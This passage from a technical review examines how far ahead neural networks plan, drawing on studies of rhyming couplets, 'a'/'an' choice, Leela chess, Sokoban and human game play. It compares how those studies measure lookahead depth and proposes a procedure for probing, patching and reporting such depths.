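1. The model writes a second line, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model completes the fragment, with no steering and no sign that the line is supposed to rhyme.

A fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every" should produce "trick" more often than usual if the model chose the earlier words to suit that rhyme. In all the models, fragments led back to the right rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Fragments written under steering led to the new family about as often as unsteered fragments led to the original one. The first line was the same with and without steering, so its subject alone can't explain the difference.

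This is good evidence that the rhyme influences earlier words, but those words may be very close to it. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B writes "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the other rhyme family, it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Both lines begin with "Soaring above", and "golden" alone would make "light" a likely completion.

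Maar and colleagues also identified two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that account for most of the steering effect in the four couplets they analysed. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they contribute substantially only at certain tokens, usually near the end of the second line. The rhyme in this model therefore probably shapes the last few words more than the whole line.

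The models also seem to represent mostly a sound in advance, rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", they changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. A probe scored on the exact word could therefore give a smaller lookahead depth than one scored on any rhyming word.

### A test that includes the next token

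Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, build the influence on earlier words into their definition of planning. They also break activations down into features, and they require two things of a feature that is active before the model writes its next token:

- **Future-token encoding.** A later token of the output is among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes.
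- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and the later token disappears from the output.

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same line about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no group of features met both requirements at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next token. The researchers call this improvisation.

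The same model does seem to plan in some programming tasks. Out of 60 tasks it solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the list's name and then a sorting rule, in which the index 1 came eight tokens after the comma. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the "1".

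The disappearance of the "1" adds little evidence of planning, because there is no place for a sorting rule once the bracket is closed. The main evidence is the change from comma to bracket, together with the claim that the feature represents the later "1". That claim can be weak. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both requirements even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later and the others seemed unrelated to the task. Such a feature might favour the comma for some other reason.

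The definition can also miss planning, because suppressing a feature might make the next token much less likely without changing which token the model picks, as often happens with Leela's moves. Nainani and colleagues also withhold a verdict, and so assign no depth, when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppression turns the output into nonsense.

### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is the simplest case of a later word shaping an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

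Hanna and Ameisen require a representation of the future word to cause that word (forward planning) and also to cause earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That would not be backward planning, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was. With the accountant, the word in between does depend on the plan:

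1. At "is", features for "accountant" become active.
2. These activate features that promote "an".
3. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

The results depend strongly on size:

| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when it is right | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never, always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, more often at 8B | Active when the model succeeds, much less so when it fails |
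| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Active in both cases |

All the models usually wrote "a" when "a" was right, which proves little because "a" is more common anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun's features cause the article by setting them to zero in sentences the models had completed correctly. This lowered the probability of "an" but hardly affected "a". In sentences the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help.

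A feature for "accountant" promotes "an" largely through the features for the article. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions had much less effect. This counts against the objection that the feature promotes "an" directly because the two words often occur together. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for the choice between "is" and "are" in "Now there is 1", where the researchers found similar planning. Models below 14B could work out such answers but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

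The noun is two tokens ahead of "is", so this gives a causal depth of two. How large a model must be to reach that depth depends on the criterion. Maar and colleagues also steered their 23 models towards nouns that need the other article, and the frequencies of "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all of them, including models with only 1 billion parameters. Even very small models therefore look two tokens ahead if any reliable shift counts. A stricter criterion is that the model reliably writes "an" when it is needed, and only the 14B model meets it out of the five Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen analysed.

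Maar and colleagues gave Gemma3 27B a similar number task, asking how many keys remain after some are lost. For one question whose answer was 3, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so in that example the steering must have changed a representation of the answer as well as the verb. But across the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

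### Forward without backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen tested the same two conditions on couplets, using 985 first lines. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. Qwen-3 14B normally rhymed about 60% of the time. After the intervention, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning.

The words in between changed as well, but this is evidence of backward planning only if the new words suit the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the steered one, and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often with either line. When they gave it the steered line without steering, it produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They conclude that the models show little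 backward planning in couplets.

This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found that the words in between lead to the rhyme in all their models, including other sizes of Qwen3. But the tests differ. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so the fragment is the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, which gives the model a strong clue regardless of the words in between. A small contribution from those words would therefore be hard to see. Both results are compatible with a weak influence on the words before the rhyme, one that makes little difference while the first line is available.

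The larger Qwen-3 models may sometimes plan a short phrase. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that promote one particular word before it is due, such as "night" before "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary stories, the models often wrote the promoted word. Few outputs stayed coherent and contained both the word and a phrase leading up to it, though this was more common in larger models. These features appeared in a small minority of couplets, and the effect was sensitive to steering strength.

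### Eight, zero or no number

One of Ma and Rui's sample lines, "as though the sky had lost its rain", has its rhyme exactly eight words after the line break. The depth one would assign for such a couplet depends on what counts as evidence:

| Criterion | Depth |
|---|---|
| A probe at the line break predicts the rhyme far better than general-text probes predict the eighth token | 8 in the largest model of each family |
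| Patching the line break redirects at least 40% of rhymes | 8 in Gemma-3-27B, 0 in the other 13 models |
| Patching the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme | No number, because early choice and late lookup give the same result |
| Suppressing the rhyme at the line break changes the next word | No number, because Ma and Rui did not test it |

A depth of zero here means only that the rhyme, the one future word tested, did not pass. Even the depth of eight for Gemma-3-27B depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 50% instead of 40%, the estimate of 63% would still pass, but its interval extends down to 48%, so five pairs of prompts are too few to be sure that the true value is above 50%.

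The depth of eight also comes from the loose rule. The strict rule would require the second to seventh words to pass as well, and Ma and Rui did not probe for those in couplets. In written reasoning, Xu and colleagues could decode only about the next two tokens. If the middle of a couplet is about as hard to predict as written reasoning, the strict rule would give a depth of two instead of eight.

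Repeated sampling gives a reason to doubt that models fix the words leading up to a rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues sampled several continuations of "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" from Gemma2 9B, without steering. One was "And stood for years, impervious to trick" and another was "And stood for years, a testament to stick". The model had the same activations at the line break each time because it had read the same text. The lines diverged because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. The activations at the line break may have favoured the rhyme sound, but they did not determine the words leading up to it or which rhyming word would end the line.

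In the accountant example, the planned noun comes right after the article being chosen. No unplanned words lie in between, so the strict and loose rules both give a depth of two.

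## Why the published figures cannot be ranked

The figures for couplets and for "an accountant" are both in tokens but come from different tests. Across text, chess and Sokoban, the unit also differs, as does almost every other choice behind the number. The table compares five headline figures and leaves out the path-finding studies, most of which measure how often a network solves puzzles of a known depth.

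| | Leela, third move | Leela, seventh move | Sokoban network | Written reasoning, 7-billion-parameter model | Couplets, Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz | Taufeeque and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Ma and Rui |
| Figure | 3 | 7 | 50 | 2 | 8, on average |
| Unit | Ply | Ply | Player's move to a neighbouring square | Token | Token |
| Includes the present step? | Yes | Yes | Hardly matters at 50 | Yes | Yes |
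| What the probe predicts | Landing square of that move | Landing square of that move | Direction in which a box next leaves a square | The token at that distance | Last word of the line |
| Probe | Bilinear | Linear | Linear, one square at a time | Nonlinear, through 256 numbers | Linear |
| Baseline | Randomised network | Randomised network | None for this figure | None | Same kind of probe on general text |
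| Score | Accuracy of the top guess | Accuracy of the top guess | Share of actual box movements predicted | Right token among the five best guesses | Share of lines in which a patch redirects the rhyme |
| Threshold | None stated (92% against 15%) | None stated (slightly above baseline) | 90% | 50% | None stated (63%) |
| Causal test and its distance | Patching, 2 plies past the present move | Patching, 6 plies past the present move | Editing, next move only | None | Patching, 3 to 6 words from where the model starts writing |
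| Examples | Puzzles that Leela solves and a weak network misses | Seven-move puzzles with looser filters | Hard levels, attempts of at least 55 steps | Reasoning on 12 tasks | Couplets that another model wrote |
| Computation before acting | One pass, 15 layers | One pass, 15 layers | At least 15 ticks of three layers, with memory | One pass of 28 layers per token, plus the text so far | One pass per token, plus the text so far |

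Only the two chess figures describe the same network in the same unit. Even these do not show that Leela's lookahead grew from three moves to seven, because Jenner and colleagues did not test any move after the third.

Some of the figures count the present step and others don't, which is the simplest difference to remove. Tele-Lens, the probe behind the two-token figure, reads the hidden state at one token and predicts the tokens after it. The first of these is the token the model is about to write, so the figure extends only one token beyond that. Without the present step, the five figures become 2, 6, 50, 1 and 7.

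### What each headline number reports

The headline figures measure three different things: the farthest detectable move, a distance at which a probe still recovers 90% of movements, and the greatest distance at which the correct token is among a probe's five best guesses at least half the time.

Applying one paper's rule to another's data gives odd results. The Sokoban probe has only five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Its five best guesses always include the right one, so the rule for tokens would give every Sokoban network, even an untrained one, an unlimited depth. Five random guesses include the right answer 7.8% of the time among the 64 squares in chess, and about 0.01% of the time among the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary.

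With a 90% threshold, Leela's third move would count, but its seventh move and GPT-J's second token would not. If depth were instead the farthest detectable step, the Sokoban network's depth would be known only to be at least 50, because its curve is still above 90% at 50 steps.

### A calculation in bits

A ply, a grid step and a token have no fixed exchange rate, because steps differ in how predictable they are. Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits. If the possible outcomes of a step have probabilities *p*, its entropy is

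*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A forced step has 0 bits of entropy, a choice between two equally likely options has 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. The entropies of independent steps add. The assumptions below are illustrative, not measurements from the studies.

| Future to predict | Illustrative assumption | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 grid steps along a corridor | At each step, 99% chance of walking on and 1% of turning back | 50 × 0.081 = 4.0 |
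| 50 grid steps with ten junctions | Three equally likely exits at each junction, everything else forced | 10 × 1.58 = 15.8 |
| Two plies in an open chess position | 30 equally likely moves each time | 2 × 4.91 = 9.8 |
| Two plies in a forcing chess puzzle | Two equally likely replies, then eight equally likely moves | 1 + 3 = 4.0 |
| Two tokens of ordinary text | 4.73 bits per token | 2 × 4.73 = 9.5 |

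(The figure for text comes from the small GPT-2 model that Wu and colleagues trained. Its cross-entropy of 3.28 equals 4.73 bits if they used natural logarithms, as is usual.)

On these assumptions, two plies in an open position contain more than twice as much information as 50 steps along a corridor. Adding ten junctions to the corridor reverses the order. The forcing puzzle contains as much information as the corridor, and it resembles the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues more closely than the open position does.

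A probe may also predict less than the full sequence of steps. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their probe for box directions leaves out the order in which the agent moves the boxes. If the agent finishes one box before starting the next, it can move four boxes in 24 orders, so the order alone could contain up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, more than the whole corridor contains.

If a model's future output is perfectly predictable, probing gives an unlimited lookahead depth. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

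### Bits beyond the input

One possible common scale is the information that activations provide about a future step beyond what the input makes easy to predict. Researchers could train the same kind of probe on the activations and on the raw input, then compute

gain at distance *k* = average of (log₂ *p*ₐ − log₂ *p*ᵢ).

Here *p*ₐ and *p*ᵢ are the probabilities that the activation probe and the input probe give to the step that actually occurs. The gain for the sequence of even numbers would be almost zero, since the input probe could predict it too. Results for plies, grid steps and tokens would all be in the same unit.

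However, the result would no longer be a distance. A total of ten bits could mean that a network gains ten bits about the next step, or one bit about each of the next ten. Adding the gains over all distances could also count the same information many times. In Sokoban, for example, an arrow that stays in place would count again at every distance. The scale also depends on the probe, and a gain doesn't show that the network uses the information.

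The published accuracies aren't enough for this conversion because each sets only a minimum on the information. If all 64 landing squares were equally common, the 92% accuracy for Leela's third move would guarantee at least 5.1 of the 6 possible bits. This follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the right answer can remain at a given error rate. The 15% from the randomised network would guarantee only 0.3 bits, but the true amount could be higher, so subtracting one minimum from the other doesn't give the gain.

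The missing numbers can be computed for two of the cases. Jenner and colleagues released their code, and Xu and colleagues their code, data and models. Both probes output probabilities, so the remaining work is mainly to rerun them and train probes on the raw input. For Sokoban, one would also need the probabilities for squares that no box leaves, which the 90% figure excludes.

### Share of the solution, real choices and own decisions

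Dividing the depth by the length of the remaining solution shows how much of the task the network has worked out. On this scale, Leela scores 100% both for detecting the third move of a three-move puzzle and for detecting the seventh move of a seven-move puzzle. The scale shows whether a network looks ahead to the end, but not how many moves ahead that is, and high scores are easier to reach on short tasks.

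Research on people gives one reason to express lookahead depth as a share of the depth a problem requires. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required a minimum planning depth of 1 to 8. At every level, the planning model that best matched their initial moves had exactly the required depth. The share would therefore have stayed the same even as the absolute depth varied with the problem.

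The principal variations in the Lichess puzzles already provide the lengths needed for chess. For Sokoban, the comparison would require the number of steps remaining at each prediction. Ordinary text has no solution to measure against, and the end of written reasoning is only a partial substitute. The smaller model of Xu and colleagues writes about 1,000 characters or slightly more per problem. At roughly four characters per token, two tokens would be less than 1% of the reasoning.

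Another approach is to count only the steps at which the network has a real choice, so that walking along a corridor adds nothing to the depth. Xu and colleagues argue that most tokens in written reasoning are confident local transitions and that a few pivotal positions account for most of the uncertainty. When they used only those positions to estimate whether the reasoning was correct, their estimates improved by up to 6 percentage points. This supports the idea that tokens shouldn't all count equally.

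Counting choices keeps the difficult parts of a sequence, but it treats a choice between two moves like a choice between twenty. It also needs a new threshold for what counts as a choice. In the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, the weak network's probabilities could provide one. The filters require that network to be fairly confident of the opponent's reply and to give the player's third move a low probability, so only the player's move would clearly count. In Sokoban, a solver would have to check at each step whether another move is equally good, and the probe results don't include this. For text, the model's own token probabilities would be enough to identify the choices.

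The published data can be used to count only the network's own later decisions. This would change Leela's figures from three and seven to one and three, and leave Sokoban at 50 and written reasoning at one. It would no longer matter that patching doesn't detect the opponent's moves. But the count would ignore the opponent's replies, on which a chess plan depends, and would still treat a step along a Sokoban corridor as equal to a chess move.

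The gain in bits seems the best of these scales for comparing how much networks have computed about the future, because it discounts what is easy to predict. But none of the four scales provides a common measure of how far ahead the networks look.

### A depth fitted to human choices

Psychologists can assign a planning depth to people without any access to internal activations. For a study of practice and skill, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a search program to people's moves in four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The program chooses a move as follows:

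1. It gives a position a quick value by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty.
2. It extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, discards moves that look much worse, and updates the values of earlier moves.
3. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. Otherwise it searches further.
4. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest value.

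The program makes human-like mistakes because it includes random noise and sometimes overlooks patterns. The researchers adjusted its ten parameters until its choices matched a given person's as closely as possible. They then ran it ten times on each of 5,482 fixed positions and averaged the length of its best line, counting the current move. For most people, this planning depth was between 4 and 6 plies.

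A planning depth of five means that the person chooses roughly like a program whose best line averages five plies. The program examines many more moves than those five. The fitted searches average 636 rounds, which *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* equates with a depth of about five.

The estimated depth depends heavily on the program's stopping rule. The program often keeps searching after its decision has settled, which people are less likely to do. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the estimated depths were lower. People's choices don't determine the threshold for this rule, so they don't determine the absolute depth either.

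Comparisons between people are much more secure. Depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session over five practice sessions, and this held across a range of stopping thresholds. Stronger players also had greater depths in all 22 versions of the program where this could be tested. The fitted program also predicted response times and eye movements, which suggests that people search in a similar way.

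The planning depth estimated by fitting a program to a player's choices is a different quantity from how far ahead a probe can detect moves. A probe can detect a future move that has no influence on the present choice, but the fitting method detects future moves only if they influence the move played and the program describes the player's thinking well enough. A player who recognised a pattern and chose the right move immediately could receive the same depth as one who calculated five plies. The planning depth is also an average over thousands of positions, whereas Cruz's figure of seven is the farthest move detected in selected puzzles.

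### Language models in the same game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* compares a human range of 4 to 6 plies with the 1.00 to 3.48 plies that language models write out in the same game, but cautions that the two procedures differ. The human figure is the length of the program's best line, while the language model figure is the depth of the deepest move the model mentions. A best line can't be longer than the deepest line in the search, so this difference favours the language models, although the stopping rule probably favours the people.

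The study also used a method closer to the human one, comparing two rules for predicting a language model's move from its written search. One rule passes values back from the deepest positions, and the other evaluates only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow rule predicted the moves better for all 13 models tested. For people, van Opheusden and colleagues found that the program did better with search than without it.

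Deleting parts of the reasoning also showed that three models can write out several plies but base their choices almost entirely on the first. Removing the final decision and every paragraph about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the paragraphs about later moves lowered this by at most 2.1 percentage points.

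### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons within one network avoid most of these problems. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the same tests to puzzles that Leela solves and to puzzles in which it overrides the solution. The probe's lower accuracy on the second set is meaningful, although the two sets contain different puzzles. The patching effects are harder to compare, because an overridden move starts with a low probability, which leaves less room for its log odds to fall.

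An even cleaner comparison changes only the computing time. In the four-in-a-row study, the language model GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger search trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The weights were identical, so the extra reasoning probably explains the difference. The corridor levels in Sokoban allow the same kind of comparison, where only the number of thinking steps changes.

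Comparing checkpoints from one training run is also sound if the examples stay the same. If researchers keep only the examples that each checkpoint solves, the sample changes along with the network. Nainani and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the version tuned to follow instructions, using programming tasks that the tuned version solves. This choice puts the base version at a disadvantage. But the base version still solved the tasks that the tuned version solves by improvising, and did worse mainly on those that involve planning, so the selection is less likely to explain the whole difference.

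Models can be compared when researchers give them the same inputs and apply the same tests. Hanna and Ameisen did this with five sizes of Qwen-3, and their results support ranking the 14B model above the smaller ones at choosing "an" to suit the noun that comes next. This ranking is based on success at a fixed distance of two tokens, so it needs no rule for turning a curve into a depth. It may not apply at other distances, because a model that does better at two tokens need not do better at eight.

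The comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B on the line about the carrot is weaker because Anthropic's researchers and Nainani et al. broke activations down into different sets of features and used different criteria. The results suggest that Haiku plans this rhyme further ahead, but part of the difference could come from the methods.

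## How to assign and report a depth

None of the studies above sets out a complete procedure for assigning a depth. The procedure below combines published advice on activation patching with ways to avoid the problems that came up in the chess, Sokoban and text studies. It is not an established standard.

1. Fix the unit and the starting point. Call the output the network is choosing now step 0, count forward from there, and say whether an opponent's moves count.
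2. Choose examples without checking whether the network gets them right, or report successes and failures separately. For each failure, record both the correct line and the line the network would play if it continued alone.
3. Fix the probe and the baselines in advance. At a minimum, train the same probe on the raw input and on a randomised network.
4. Measure decoding at every distance on the same examples, and continue until the score falls to the baseline.
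5. Intervene at every distance on those examples, with a control intervention each time.
6. Apply a threshold chosen in advance to the lower end of the confidence interval.
7. Publish the whole curve, as numbers in a table, beside the depth.

Selecting only the puzzles the network solves changes the kind of example as well as the number. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that, in a general collection of Lichess puzzles, 57% of the overridden puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Small choices about the probe may matter less, but researchers have to check to know. Jenner and colleagues tried other probe sizes and found that they worked about equally well.

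### Choosing the intervention

A patch can remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one. Removal can miss a component that has a duplicate. Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoration has the opposite weakness. If the output needs both components A and B, restoring only one has no effect, although corrupting either one breaks the output. It is therefore worth doing both kinds of patching. The chess studies only removed information, so they could miss a future move that Leela stores in two places.

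A late activation already contains the results of earlier layers, so restoring the first move's target square just before the output could bring back Leela's choice regardless of what that choice depended on. A test of the third move should therefore restore that move's square before layer 12, where head L12H12 passes the information on.

Activation patching locates different parts of a model's computation depending on the corrupted input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt locates where it handles the language. For lookahead, the original and corrupted inputs should differ in the future step and in as little else as possible.

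Adding random noise is a poor way to corrupt an input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name, and on clean sentences they gave it 58% of their attention. After the researchers added noise, these heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered only 49% of the model's preference for the right name. When the researchers swapped a name instead of adding noise, restoring the same heads recovered all of it.

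Setting an activation to zero can also push it outside its normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement value *v* on one scale. If *a* is the activation on the clean input and *a*′ the activation on its matched counterpart, the dose is

λ = (*a* + *a*′ − 2*v*) / (*a*′ − *a*).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the matched value. If *a* is 5 and *a*′ is 3, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −4, four times as far from the midpoint as the swap. Zeroing therefore gives each example a different dose, whereas a matched swap always gives −1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes replacing an activation with one from another input of the same task as a way to avoid unnatural values, though this requires constructing paired examples.

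Log odds are a safer measure than probability, which can't fall below zero. If the correct move starts at 5.8%, as in the puzzle with the queen's capture on f1, even the strongest intervention can't lower its probability by more than 5.8 percentage points. Another option is the gap between the scores of the correct move and a chosen rival. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this gap can change just because the patch lowers the rival's score, so one should also check each score separately. The report should also include the share of examples in which the network's chosen move changes.

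Researchers also have to decide how many sites to patch at once. In one experiment in *Towards Best Practices*, patching 3, 5 and 10 adjacent layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found almost no effect on the rhyme from patching the top one, two or three attention heads, but patching five redirected 46% of lines. A single-site patch at every distance is a good start. If it finds no effect, a joint patch may still find the step, although it can't show which site holds it. The control for a joint patch should be the same number of randomly chosen sites.

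### When a patch misses a step

A network can compensate for a patch. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, so multiplying every patching effect by a constant can't correct for it.

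Up to about 30% of the repair seen after disabling a head has been attributed to normalisation, the step that rescales activations. Disabling a head usually shrinks the total activation, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. Holding the rescaling fixed during the intervention removes this part of the repair.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how large the problem can be. They disabled the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, and the score gap between the right and wrong names changed by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Disabling these heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added up. To find such backups, they measure each component *u* twice:

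growth = effect of disabling *u* after the main components are gone − effect of disabling *u* in the intact network.

This measure scored 0.941 at separating the backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure taken only on the intact network scored 0.665. The result also depended on which heads were disabled first. Disabling other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage gave a score of 0.40.

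Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently, arguing that the later components already oppose the signal in the intact network and that this opposition shrinks when the signal does. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. They studied only this task and the name task, so it is unclear how general the explanation is.

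The difference matters for causal depth. Suppose a representation of a future step adds 1 unit to the score of the present move:

| What the other component does | Loss from removing the future step | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|
| Stays inactive, then replaces 70% of the lost signal | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Always cancels 70% of the signal | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the top row, the single patch understates how much the network can use the future step, whereas in the bottom row 0.3 is the step's true net influence. A joint patch distinguishes the two cases. At each distance where a single patch has little effect, one should therefore keep that patch in place, remeasure the other candidate sites, and add to the patch any whose effect has grown.

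In the overridden chess puzzles, cutting L13H3 along with L12H12 exposed a backup of this kind. If joint patches also fail, the report should list the step as "not detected", because the network may store it somewhere else.

### When the effect comes from something else

A patch can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the future step. Ma and Rui tested for general damage by replacing the activation of the rhyme word with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather. These replacements produced the new rhyme very rarely, if at all, while the real patch produced it 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B on one pair of prompts. The controls rule out general damage as the explanation, but the activation might still contain the old rhyme word rather than a choice of the next one.

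Cruz found a related problem in Leela's last layer, where patching squares outside the principal variation suddenly had a large effect. Most of this effect came from the target square of Leela's top move on the corrupted board. The patch presumably adds information favoring that move, which lowers the odds of the original move without removing information about any future step.

In the middle layers, the main worry is that the third move's square also holds facts about the present position. A control for this changes the future line while leaving those facts alone, and then does the reverse. For the knight sacrifice on g6, followed by mate with the rook on h4, one could patch h4 from three altered boards:

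| Change to the board | Present facts about h4 | Line ending with the rook on h4 | Effect to expect if the future move matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the king an escape square on g8 | Same | No longer mates | Large |
| Add a white pawn on g3, guarding h4 | Different | Still mates | Small |
| Move a piece that affects neither | Same | Still mates | Close to none |

If the pawn on g3 has as large an effect as the escape square, the original patching result is little evidence of lookahead. A chess program can check which pieces attack or can reach h4, and whether the line still works. This control needs a new set of boards, because the filters used by Jenner and colleagues require the original first move to become bad and would exclude the last two boards.

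It would be more convincing to also predict the direction of the change. One could patch in the third move from a board where a different first move is best, and check whether Leela switches to that first move. The features that Lin and colleagues extracted from a newer Leela network are a narrower target for patching than a whole square. Swapping only the features for the rook's mating move would leave most of the other information on h4 in place.

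### Thresholds and uncertainty

A confidence interval should reflect the number of independent examples. When Ma and Rui patched the line break at one layer, they resampled the five pairs of prompts and got an interval of 48% to 78%. When they patched it at every layer, they treated the 100 sampled lines as independent and got 57% to 75%. The second interval is 60% as wide, although both experiments had the same number of prompts.

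The loose rule, which takes the farthest step that passes, is especially vulnerable to chance. Suppose a network has no information at any of 20 distances, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a false pass. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%,

and that pass could set the depth at any of the 20 distances. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of distances brings the overall chance back to about 2.5%. Picking the best of many layers creates the same problem, so researchers should choose the layer on one part of the examples and measure the score on the rest.

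### Two depths and a joint depth

The report should give decodable depth and causal depth as separate numbers. A joint depth can then be added, defined as

the largest *k* at which the same future step passes both tests.

Under the loose rule, the joint depth can be smaller than both the decodable depth and the causal depth. Suppose decoding passes at steps 1, 2, 3 and 6, and patching passes at 1, 2 and 4. The decodable depth is then 6 and the causal depth is 4, but the joint depth is 2 because no later step passes both tests. Under the strict rule, which requires every nearer step to pass, the joint depth always equals the smaller of the other two depths (here 2). Both tests should use the same examples, or the joint depth may combine a step decoded in one kind of position with an effect found in another.

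If the test passes at the farthest distance tried, the depth is a lower bound, and the report should use "at least". A failure at a greater distance shows only that this probe or patch didn't detect the step, so it doesn't set an upper bound on what the network represents.

### A report for Leela

The published results fill in part of such a report:

| | Third move | Fifth move | Seventh move |
|---|---|---|---|
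| Distance past the present move | 2 plies | 4 plies | 6 plies |
| Examples | About 22,500 solved puzzles | Longer puzzles from the same collection | 2,200 puzzles with looser filters |
| Probe accuracy | 92% ± 1 | Plotted only | Plotted only, slightly above the random network |
| Same probe on a randomised network | 15% ± 2 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| Same probe on the raw board | Missing | Missing | Missing |
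| Fall in log odds after patching | 1.88 ± 0.04 | Plotted only, from strong to almost none | Plotted only, small in most sets |
| Fall from control squares | 0.55 ± 0.01 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| Restoring the move's square | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Boards that separate present facts from the future line | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Puzzles that Leela gets wrong | Up to 79% decoded, patching effect in 85.9% | Missing | Missing |

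For the third move, the decoding margin is 77 percentage points and the patching margin is 1.88 − 0.55 = 1.33 in log odds, with an uncertainty of at most 0.05. Patching the tested square therefore leaves the odds of the correct move at about a quarter of what they are after patching the strongest control square. With illustrative thresholds of 50 points and 1 unit of log odds, the third move passes both tests. The report must also state that the depth counts only Leela's own moves, because patching doesn't detect the opponent's replies.

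The fifth move has good qualitative support but no published values to compare with a threshold. Cruz found its strongest patching effect in set 11223 but shows probe curves only for sets 12345 and 1123456, so a joint depth would have to use a set with a weaker patching effect. For the seventh move, set 1123456 has both probing and patching evidence, but both are weak. The description of the probe also needs clarifying, since Cruz calls it linear in the main text and bilinear in an appendix.

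The strongest depth claim these results support is that, in puzzles that Leela solves and a much weaker network misses, Leela has a joint depth of at least 2 plies past the present move, counting only its own moves and using the thresholds above. Some types of longer puzzle also provide evidence of an influence from 4 plies ahead, and weaker evidence of one from 6, but neither has a published margin. Even the 2-ply figure assumes that the patching effect comes from the future move rather than from present facts about its square. The altered boards would test this assumption.
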